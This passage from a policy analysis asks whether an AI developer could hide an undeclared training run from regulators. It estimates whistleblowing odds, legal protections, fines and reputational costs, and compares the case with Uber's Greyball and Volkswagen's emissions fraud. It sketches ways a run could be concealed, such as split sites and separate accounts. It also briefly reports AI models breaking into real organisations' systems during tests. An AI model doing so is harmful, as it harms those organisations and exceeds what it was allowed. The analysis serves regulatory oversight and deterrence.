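Reports on new models usually credit the people who worked on them. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) names more than 3,000 people, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) more than 500, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) about 200. Many of these people would know little about the scale of the training run, because the lists include those who prepared data or tested the finished model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is more useful because it sorts contributors by task, and it lists about 20 people who monitored the training run.

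To recognise a breach, an employee would need to know both how much compute the model used and what the company had told the regulator, and few jobs involve both.

| Group | What they would normally know | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | The model's size and amount of data, and so its compute | What the company reported |
| Infrastructure staff | Which sites and accounts did the work | Whether the jobs produced one model |
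| Finance staff | What the chips and electricity cost | What the chips were doing |
| Lawyers and compliance staff | What the company reported | The true compute total |
| Senior managers | Potentially all of this | How the engineers had recorded the work |

Engineers would not find it odd for several sites to share a training run, but they might be more suspicious of separate accounts with no technical purpose or an instruction to keep compute figures out of documents.

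Some of the missing information is public. An engineer who knew that a released model had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP might notice that it had no transparency report in California and was not on the European Commission's list of models with systemic risk. But the engineer would have to know the rules, and could easily assume that the company's lawyers had handled it.

As a rough guess, 20 people might know about a plan to evade reporting, 100 might know enough about the model's compute to discover the breach, and 500 might know only that the run was split across several sites.

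Using many small sites would involve more people. Rahman points out that every site needs staff to buy, install and maintain its equipment, and that any of them could report it. His cheapest arrangement for 10^26 FLOP uses 4,706 sites. If one technician looked after 50 of them, the developer would need about 94 technicians. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that nobody could guarantee that technicians at tens of thousands of sites would stay silent.

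That argument concerns a proposed treaty that would ban the training itself and reward people for reporting it. Under today's laws the training is legal, so a technician who knew only about the chips would have no breach to report. A developer that used three of its existing data centres would also need hardly any extra staff.

### The chance that somebody reports it

Suppose that n people know about the breach and that each has a probability q of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently:

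chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The table uses two values of q, 0.0245% and 1%. The first is the highest of three estimates that Grimes (2016) derived in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* from real scandals. The second is an assumption.

| People who know | q = 0.0245%, one year | q = 0.0245%, three years | q = 1%, one year | q = 1%, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18% | 45% |
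| 100 | 2.4% | 7.1% | 63% | 95% |
| 500 | 12% | 31% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The result depends as much on q as on the number of people who know. At the lower rate, a company where 500 people knew would have an 88% chance of going a year without a report. At the higher rate, its chance would be lower than that even if only 20 people knew. The bottom row applies only if all 500 understood that the company was breaking the law, which is unlikely.

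A report also might not lead to detection. If 100 people knew and q were 1%, but the regulator followed up and proved only half of the reports it received, employees would add about 32% to p, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, instead of 63%.

### Why employees do not decide independently

People at the same company share managers, contracts and beliefs about whether reporting is worthwhile. Suppose that at half of all companies nobody would ever report, while at the other half each person has a 2% chance of doing so. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a report from a group of 100 falls:

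0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100) ≈ 43%

The 63% chance of a report assumes that employees decide independently, so it is too high if loyalty or fear affects everyone at a company in the same way. Each employee may also leave reporting to someone else, in which case q, the chance that any one of them reports, falls as more people find out.

Publicity can make people more willing to report. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) found that tips from employees at nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15% after OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, announced that a company had broken safety rules. The effect was stronger when the announcement mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or received news coverage. A well-publicised compute-reporting case could similarly encourage reports at other developers, but there has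 been no such case yet.

### Grimes's model and its critics

Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. He took three exposed scandals, assumed that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to the yearly chance that any one person involved would reveal it.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
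|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| Tuskegee study, which denied treatment to men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure. With the highest rate, his formula gives about 42 people.

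His formula differs slightly from the simple one above. He calculates the chance of at least one leak in a year, then treats it as the average number of leaks per year. The two methods nearly agree when leaks are rare, but for 500 people and a 1% rate, his gives a 63% chance of exposure in the first year instead of 99%.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that Grimes studied only scandals that came out. Nobody knows how many others stayed secret, so the true rate could be lower. Hagen also criticises him for counting whole institutions instead of the people in a position to know, which makes the rate look too low. Grimes acknowledged both problems. An example of the overcounting is his figure of 500 FBI forensic staff, although only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28 people, the same method gives a yearly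 rate of about 0.44%, 18 times the rate with 500.

Hagen also reports an objection from another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed these scandals had discovered the wrongdoing but were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, for example, revealed PRISM but did not plan it. A developer would therefore have to worry about the 100 employees who could discover the breach as well as the 20 who had agreed to it. Dentith adds that people can take part in a conspiracy without knowing its purpose, as most engineers on a split run might.

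A reader's comment on the journal's website, nmrqip's *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), pointed out that Grimes's formula fails when the number of conspirators changes. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out went down, which is impossible. The error does not affect groups of constant size. Grimes accepted the point, and his later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time instead. Another commenter objected to drawing a general rate from three cases when the rate in one was more than 50 times higher than in the others.

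Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to achieve their aims. The one-year figures would matter most for a developer that needed secrecy only until release.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. It used roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought each fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The media and regulators outside finance each accounted for 13%.

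Employees may have helped expose more than the 17% of frauds credited to them, because some could have secretly tipped off journalists. But the study covers only frauds that came out, so 17% is not the chance that an employee will expose any given fraud. The study also does not show how many employees knew and kept quiet.

Money seems to motivate employees to report fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies receive much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for rewards under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees had any effect.

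*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested the effect of rewards more directly, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. Appeals courts in some parts of the United States had made decisions that increased whistleblowers' potential rewards. In those areas, the number of lawsuits rose by 6.9% relative to other areas. The government also investigated the cases for 36.5% longer, and more of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the larger rewards did not mainly attract weak claims.

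If a similar reward raised q by 6.9%, from 1% to 1.069%, the chance of at least one report from 100 people in a year would rise only from 63% to 66%. Introducing a reward where none exists might have a larger effect, but the study did not measure that.

Retaliation is common. In 82% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, the employee claimed that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Dey and colleagues note that this figure rests on only 17 people, but their own much larger sample shows a similar pattern. According to the whistleblowers' lawsuits, companies fired them in more than a third of cases and left them alone in 21%. Companies opened an internal investigation in 6%.

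The longer-term costs were smaller than those figures suggest. Dey and colleagues estimated that whistleblowers earned up to 8.6% less than similar coworkers, or about $6,500 a year. They could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of that loss. AI researchers have much more to lose. Someone on the $424,906 salary that The Future Society found at Anthropic would lose about $36,500 a year from an 8.6% cut, and the same reward would cover less than four years.

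A report can also affect a company's later behaviour. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that for at least two years after an employee's allegation, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than comparable companies did. The sample came from retaliation complaints and covered 317 companies, according to a summary by the law firm JGL Law. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out that this leaves out whistleblowers who never made such a complaint. Their companies may have responded differently.

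### Whether the law would protect the employee

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

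Disclosing undeclared compute alone would probably not qualify. A large model is not necessarily dangerous, and California does not require developers to report how much compute a model used. An employee who revealed only that a model had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not have described a violation, but the disclosure would qualify if the employee added that the company had released the model without a transparency report.

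SB 53's definition of protected employees leaves out most training engineers and accountants. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills much of this gap by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of state or federal law. But it would probably not protect an employee in California who reported a breach of EU law.

The EU whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors and former employees, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Failing to notify is itself a breach, so a report about undeclared compute could qualify without evidence of danger. The whistleblower would need reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to use it against an American employer. Dey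 and colleagues note that it also does not require countries to offer rewards.

The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider, including engineers and contractors. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they use a secure inbox, where they can also answer follow-up questions anonymously. The office's two other complaint channels are not anonymous. Anonymity would help an employee less if only 20 people knew about the breach, because the details in the report could reveal who wrote it.

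American federal law offers little protection to someone who reports undeclared compute. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. It would protect employees and contractors who report a serious danger from AI or an AI-related breach of federal law. Since no federal law now requires compute reports, the bill would help in such a case only if Congress also passed a law requiring them, such as the FRONTIER Act.

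Rewards are even harder to obtain. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, but only for breaches of securities law. An employee might qualify if a developer had misled investors about its compliance, for example in a prospectus. The False Claims Act would help only if the developer had also cheated the government, such as by making a false statement in a federal contract.

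Rahman suggests a similar reward for reporting unauthorised training runs. He notes that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. If whistleblowers received 10% to 30% of a compute penalty, a $1 million fine would yield $100,000 to $300,000, and the $1.2 billion maximum EU fine for the company in the previous section would yield $120 million to $360 million. A well-paid engineer might not come forward for the first amount but probably would for the second.

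### Contracts, shares and loyalty

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that employees receive only if they stay for a set time. If an engineer were due another $1 million in shares and had a one-in-three chance of dismissal, roughly the rate in Dey and colleagues' sample, the expected loss would be about $333,000, more than twice the $140,000 reward. A scandal could also reduce the value of shares the engineer already owned. That risk matters less once employees can sell their shares, as Anthropic's listing should eventually allow.

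Loyalty could also keep staff silent. An employee might believe that their company is more careful than its rivals, and that reporting it would help a less careful one win. But many people join AI companies because they worry about safety, and they may be unusually willing to report a company that hides a model from regulators. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of a "defectible" conspiracy. Under this idea, a secret is likely to come out if a participant would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. A clear conscience could be part of that gain, but at present an AI employee would have a lot to lose and would probably receive no money.

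Companies can also use contracts to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days, Altman apologised and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms or cancel their shares.

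In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to stop using such agreements. Six of them withheld their names. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts required employees to get the company's permission before giving information to federal regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the commission. Federal trade-secret law also protects people who confidentially disclose trade secrets to an official to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee can therefore lawfully report some things that their contract requires them to keep secret, but they may not know this or may not want to risk a lawsuit.

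The dispute is evidence both for and against the idea that somebody would talk. Employees did expose the agreements, and OpenAI quickly changed its policy. But others had signed them before Kokotajlo refused to, without the public hearing about it. So employees can stay silent even at a company whose staff include some of the industry's most outspoken critics.

Former employees have continued to criticise AI companies. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a public warning about the state of the world, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and criticised its plans for advertising. Neither accused their former employer of hiding a model from a regulator. Suchir Balaji came closer to reporting a breach in October 2024, when he told the *New York Times* that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. He had helped gather the data but spoke publicly only after leaving.

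Insiders exposed Greyball, Uber's tool for avoiding city inspectors, only after the company had used it for about three years. A similar delay would make it hard for a regulator to stop a 90-day training run, although the regulator could still penalise the AI company later.

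## What being caught would cost

The maximum fine for leaving a model unreported ranges from $1 million in California to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU. The American fines would outweigh what a large developer saved on paperwork by evading, but little else. The developer has more to fear from losing sales in Europe or being prosecuted for lying, though a missing report alone might lead to neither.

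### Fines under the AI laws

| Law | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |

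The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out the EU limits. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act* interprets turnover as the whole corporate group's, so a parent company could not reduce the fine by training the model in a small subsidiary.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It could therefore fine a company that carelessly left out part of its compute, without proving a plan to evade. The same maximum fine applies to a provider that gives misleading answers to a formal request or refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.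 The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In the three American states, the attorney general brings the case and must prove that a large developer failed to publish or file a required document, failed to report an incident, broke its own safety framework or made a prohibited false statement. These grounds are nearly identical in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of the penalty sections mentions intent, but California and Illinois exempt a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Those two states ban false statements about catastrophic risk and the safety framework, so a false compute figure would not necessarily violate the ban.

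These fines apply only to large developers, and the penalty sections set none for a smaller company that fails to publish its transparency report. Private parties can't sue over a missing report. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes one exception in California, for employees who suffer retaliation after reporting a risk.

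A large developer that operates a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a disclosure statement, or with a false one, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) and the Illinois statute. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about five minutes of revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion annually. Neither section mentions a court order to stop operating, so it is unclear whether a state could obtain one. Both states will publish a list of companies that have filed, which would make a missing company easy to notice but would not expose a second, hidden model at a company already on the list.

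California legislators had considered larger fines. They cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a $500 million training run, those caps would be $50 million and $150 million. However, SB 1047 reserved these penalties for violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, so they might not have applied to a missing report.

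### Lying to federal officials or investors

Some general American laws carry prison sentences, but prosecutors have to prove more than a missing report.

| Offence | What a prosecutor must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to the federal government (18 USC 1001) | The statement was false and could have influenced an official decision, and the person knew it was false and knew that lying was unlawful | 5 years |
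| Securities fraud | The person willfully deceived investors about something important | 20 years |
| False certification of a company's accounts | The chief executive or finance chief knew that the report they certified broke the rules or misrepresented the company's finances | 10 years, or 20 if willful |

Section 1001 also covers concealment, but only if the person had a duty to disclose the information, and no federal law imposes one for training compute. The section also does not generally cover a false figure sent to the European Commission or a state. It would matter if a developer lied in response to questions about its models from a federal agency or a congressional investigation.

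A court can fine a company convicted of a federal crime up to twice what it gained. With L equal to 2G, the deterrence condition becomes:

G < p × 2G, so p > 0.5

A fine of this kind would deter evasion of any size if the chance of detection and conviction were above 50%. But prosecutors would have to prove the gain to a jury, and it is hard to show how much a company earned by releasing a model a month early.

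Securities law also punishes lies more readily than silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a half-truth under the main anti-fraud rule, but not over silence alone. A listed developer that never mentioned its compute filings would therefore be safer than one that claimed to obey every AI law while hiding a model. Investors would have to show that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. They would not have to prove intent if the false statement was in a prospectus.

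The fines in the AI laws mainly affect companies, not their managers. To convict an executive of any of the offences in the table, a prosecutor needs evidence of what that person knew, such as messages or testimony from colleagues. Food and drug law is stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem, though his fine was only $250.

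Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, but executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. The threat of prison could therefore deter executives who expect to leave before any fine, but no compute reporting law provides for it.

### A company with $40 billion in revenue

A penalty deters evasion if the gain from evading is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection (G < p × L). The table uses this condition to show how large a gain each penalty could outweigh for a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion. The chances of detection are assumptions, because estimates of how likely an employee is to report a hidden run vary enormously.

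| What the developer would lose | Amount | Chance of detection | Deters gains below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state fine | $1 million | 50% | $0.5 million |
| Fines for five violations in each of three states | $31 million | 50% | $15.5 million |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.2 billion | 30% | $360 million |
| Maximum EU fine, paid three years later | $0.9 billion in today's money | 30% | $270 million |
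| Maximum EU fine and three months of EU sales | $2.45 billion | 30% | $735 million |

By The Future Society's figures, a developer that already had a regulated model would save about $470,000 in evaluation and documentation costs by hiding another. If the developer had a 50% chance of being caught, the expected cost of a single state fine would barely exceed even that saving.

Getting a model to market sooner is worth far more. If a new model raises revenue by 20% and the company keeps half the increase, as assumed earlier, a month's lead would be worth about $333 million to this developer. The maximum EU fine would deter it from evading reporting to gain a one-month lead, but not a two-month lead.

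The Commission might also fine it much less than the maximum. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, a record under EU privacy law, but this was about 1% of the company's turnover, and the legal maximum was 4%. In this example, a 1% fine would be $400 million. At a 30% chance of detection, that would deter evasion that gained the company less than $120 million, the value of about 11 days' lead.

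Repeated violations can raise the total. Suppose the developer hid a model for a year, publishing no transparency report and omitting the model from four quarterly summaries of internal risk. If a court counted each document as a separate violation, the maximum would be $5 million in California, $13 million in Illinois and $13 million in New York, for a total of $31 million.

The effect of repetition is less predictable in the EU, because Article 101 does not explain how the 3% limit applies to several hidden models. With a 30% chance of detecting each of three models independently, the chance of finding at least one is:

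1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If discovering one hidden model exposed all three and the Commission could impose only one $1.2 billion fine, the expected penalty would be about $788 million. That would deter the developer only if it gained less than $263 million from hiding each model, so hiding three would be more attractive than hiding one. If the Commission could impose the maximum fine for each model separately, the threshold would rise to $788 million per model.

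Delay weakens a fine because money paid later is worth less. At a 10% annual cost of capital, a $1.2 billion fine due in three years is equivalent to about $900 million now. But a fast-growing company might not benefit from the delay. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which probably means the year before the fine, as in EU competition law. If the developer's turnover had doubled by then, the maximum would be $2.4 billion, equivalent to about $1.8 billion now.

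The last row assumes that the EU provides a quarter of the developer's revenue and that the developer keeps half of that revenue after running costs. Three months without EU sales would then cost it $1.25 billion, slightly more than the fine. If the Commission restricted only the hidden model, customers could go back to the previous one, and the developer would lose only the new model's additional sales, minus running costs, or about $250 million over the same period.

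### Whether customers and investors would punish the company

When a company's misconduct becomes public, its market value often falls by more than the expected fine. Economists attribute much of the difference to lost reputation, meaning the sales the company will lose and the worse terms it can expect from suppliers and lenders.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, 2008) estimated the losses of 585 companies that faced enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar of inflated market value, a company lost that dollar when the misreporting was revealed, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

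The researchers calculated the reputational loss by subtracting the other two amounts from the total fall in market value. The result therefore includes any error in those amounts and the effect of any other bad news that reached investors at the same time.

By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found little sign of a reputational loss. Companies' market value fell by about as much as their fines, damages and clean-up costs.

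The usual explanation is that people punish a company for harming them. Investors who relied on false accounts have reason to doubt the next ones, and lenders may charge the company more. Pollution mostly harms people who live near a factory, while the factory's customers get the same product as before.

British evidence supports this explanation. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, examines financial companies that British regulators punished. Reputational losses averaged almost nine times the financial penalties, but they occurred only when the misconduct harmed customers or investors. When it harmed third parties, the company's share price did not fall and may have risen slightly.

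An undeclared training run would probably follow the pattern of environmental violations if the developer's only offence was failing to file a report. The model would work just as well for customers, and most of the added risk would fall on the public. Investors might even welcome the earlier release.

The loss could be larger if the company had lied to hide the run. A bank that gives a developer confidential data relies on the developer's promises about how the data will be used, and might trust those promises less after learning that the developer had deceived a regulator. Businesses that had built products on the model would also suffer if the Commission restricted it, much as Volkswagen's customers were left with cars that broke emissions rules. If the developer had disguised the training by recording it as customer service, its accounts would be false, and the 2008 study found that investors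 punished that kind of misconduct heavily.

In the example, the maximum EU fine alone deters evasion that would gain a firm less than $360 million. Adding a reputational loss of 7.5 times the fine would raise that threshold to about $3 billion. The higher figure is probably too high, because the average legal penalty in the study was only $23.5 million and reputational losses may not grow in proportion to the fine.

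### Political reaction and the threat of a ban

A hidden run would attract more political attention now than it would have a year ago. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations, according to Help Net Security. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats who take control of Congress in January have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Lau and colleagues also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate.

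If a company were caught evading compute reporting, the discovery could lead to congressional hearings and stricter laws. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, already wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Opponents of that power would find it harder to argue that voluntary disclosure was enough if a large developer had just hidden a model. The company could also lose government customers, since federal agencies can exclude contractors they consider dishonest, usually for up to three years.

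Political connections can also protect a company. Lau and colleagues describe a *New York Times* report on Megaspeed, a data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that the US Commerce Department investigated for suspected chip smuggling. Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The case is one reason to doubt that strong public concern always produces quick enforcement, though the sequence of events does not prove that Nvidia influenced the transfer.

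The EU can impose fines, and its AI Office can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability, according to Mondaq. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

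Regulators may hesitate to issue such an order if many people depend on the model, because a ban could harm businesses that had no part in the developer's breach. American prosecutors faced a similar problem after they convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. The firm collapsed, thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors then made more use of agreements that let companies avoid conviction by paying penalties and changing their behaviour.

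Regulators can still restrict a popular product, however. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks until OpenAI made changes. Fewer businesses relied on ChatGPT then, so the decision was easier than it would be now. But the Commission could reduce the disruption by letting customers keep using an older model while it restricted the new one.

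A developer could also try to end a restriction quickly by filing the missing notification and starting the required safety work. The three-month exclusion in the example is therefore more likely if the developer skipped the safety tests or the Commission no longer believed the developer's claims about its models.

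## Uber's Greyball and Volkswagen as cases of deliberate deception

Some large companies have deceived regulators for years even though they risked serious consequences if caught. Uber hid its cars from inspectors, and Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Regulators were already watching both companies, so the cases are relevant to the argument that a large AI developer is too conspicuous to hide a training run.

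### Greyball

Uber often entered cities without the permits that local officials required. Inspectors gathered evidence by posing as customers and ordering rides through its app. Uber used a tool called Greyball to tag accounts that it thought belonged to officials, then cancelled their rides or showed them cars that did not exist.

The *New York Times* revealed Greyball on 3 March 2017, after four current and former employees described the tool and supplied documents. The newspaper reported that at least 50 people at Uber knew about it and that some doubted it was ethical or legal. Uber's legal department had approved it. The company defended the wider programme that included Greyball as protection against people who might attack drivers or disrupt its business.

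Portland, Oregon, then held an official inquiry. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber tagged 17 accounts in Portland, 16 of which belonged to officials. Uber refused 29 ride requests from three of the account holders between 5 and 19 December 2014. The programme had begun as early as 2014 and was still running in March 2017, mostly outside the United States. Uber had also used it in Boston, Las Vegas, France, Australia, China and South Korea.

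On 5 December 2014, a Portland official booked four Uber rides in half an hour outside a concert hall, and all four drivers cancelled. The city described the cancellations in a court filing, but learned that Greyball was the cause only from a newspaper report, 27 months after they happened.

To find out whether Uber was still deceiving inspectors, the bureau compared inspections of cars that officers ordered through the app with inspections of drivers they walked up to at the airport, where Uber could not choose whom to send. Drivers did about equally well in both, which suggests that Uber had stopped, though the bureau warned that it could not prove this. The bureau also surveyed 60 other agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven suspected that a ride-hailing company had used such a tool on them and four said they had evidence. Only two had a procedure for checking the data that companies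 gave them.

The consequences for Uber were mild at first. Five days after the newspaper's report, the company said it would stop using Greyball against officials (Fortune, 2017). Portland closed its inquiry in September without finding further wrongdoing (Willamette Week, *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber*, 2017) and imposed no further penalties (The Register, *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball*, 2017). Federal prosecutors in northern California also opened an inquiry, but it does not appear to have led to charges over Greyball.

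London's regulator, Transport for London, was tougher and refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017. One of its four reasons was the way Uber had explained Greyball. Uber said it had never used the tool against officials in Britain. It kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a court gave it a 15-month licence after it had admitted past failings and changed its management. Because the regulator licensed Uber's whole business in the city, it could threaten far more than a fine, but the threat lasted less than a year.

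In 2022 the ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reported from a leak known as the Uber Files that Uber had also shown officials fake versions of its app in the Netherlands, Belgium, Russia, Bulgaria, Denmark, Spain and other countries. During raids on its offices in six countries, Uber cut off computers from company servers so that investigators could not seize documents. A spokeswoman for Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, replied that this deleted no data and that the legal department had approved it. Uber said it had not obstructed regulators in this way since 2017. The source, Uber's former chief lobbyist in Europe, Mark MacGann, came forward about five years after the date of the last leaked document.

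### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen wanted to sell more diesel cars in the United States, where stricter limits on harmful nitrogen oxide emissions applied fully from the 2007 model year. In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company admitted that its managers had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the limits and attracted enough buyers. Its engineers instead wrote software that recognised an official test and controlled emissions properly only during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

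Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi did something similar with larger engines, which used a fluid to clean their exhaust. Using enough fluid to comply would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have left less room for luggage. Audi's engineers feared that both changes would put off buyers.

Volkswagen's deception lasted from 2006 to 2015 and involved about 585,000 vehicles in the United States. The company put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

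The plea agreement describes six supervisors who knew about the software. All ranked below the management board, though one oversaw about 10,000 employees. Engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 two other supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the software. Some employees objected again before a supervisor approved an improved version in 2013. These managers did not have to pay the eventual fines, which fits the earlier objection that the deterrence condition wrongly treats a company as a single decision-maker.

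Outsiders exposed the fraud. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. California's regulator then questioned the company for more than a year, while employees gave false explanations and the company kept selling the cars.

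The regulators' power to block sales seems to have been decisive. They threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not sell without certification. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception two weeks later. Meanwhile, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many after a company lawyer made remarks they took as advice to do so.

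Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017. The criminal fine was $2.8 billion, although federal sentencing guidelines suggested at least $17.1 billion. Prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation and then subtracted the $11 billion that Volkswagen had agreed to pay customers and an environmental fund:

$17.1 billion × 0.8 − $11 billion ≈ $2.7 billion

Civil penalties added $1.5 billion. The three amounts total $15.3 billion, or about $26,000 for each affected vehicle in the United States. Volkswagen also promised to invest $2 billion over ten years in infrastructure for zero-emission vehicles and in promoting them. Its worldwide costs eventually passed €30 billion.

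If Volkswagen had expected to earn $3,000 on each of the 585,000 vehicles, its expected gain would have been $1.76 billion. With a loss of $15.3 billion, the deterrence condition would hold if the chance of detection were above 11.5%. Either the managers thought discovery was less likely than that, or they did not make the calculation. The earliest presentation on possible fines mentioned in the plea agreement was in April 2014, after the road tests.

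Some Volkswagen managers and engineers went to prison. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced charges against six executives and employees in January 2017. An American court sentenced the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years and the engineer James Liang to 40 months. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive during the deception, denied wrongdoing, and a German court suspended his trial because of his health.

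### Comparison with an undeclared training run

| | Greyball | Volkswagen | Undeclared training run |
|---|---|---|---|
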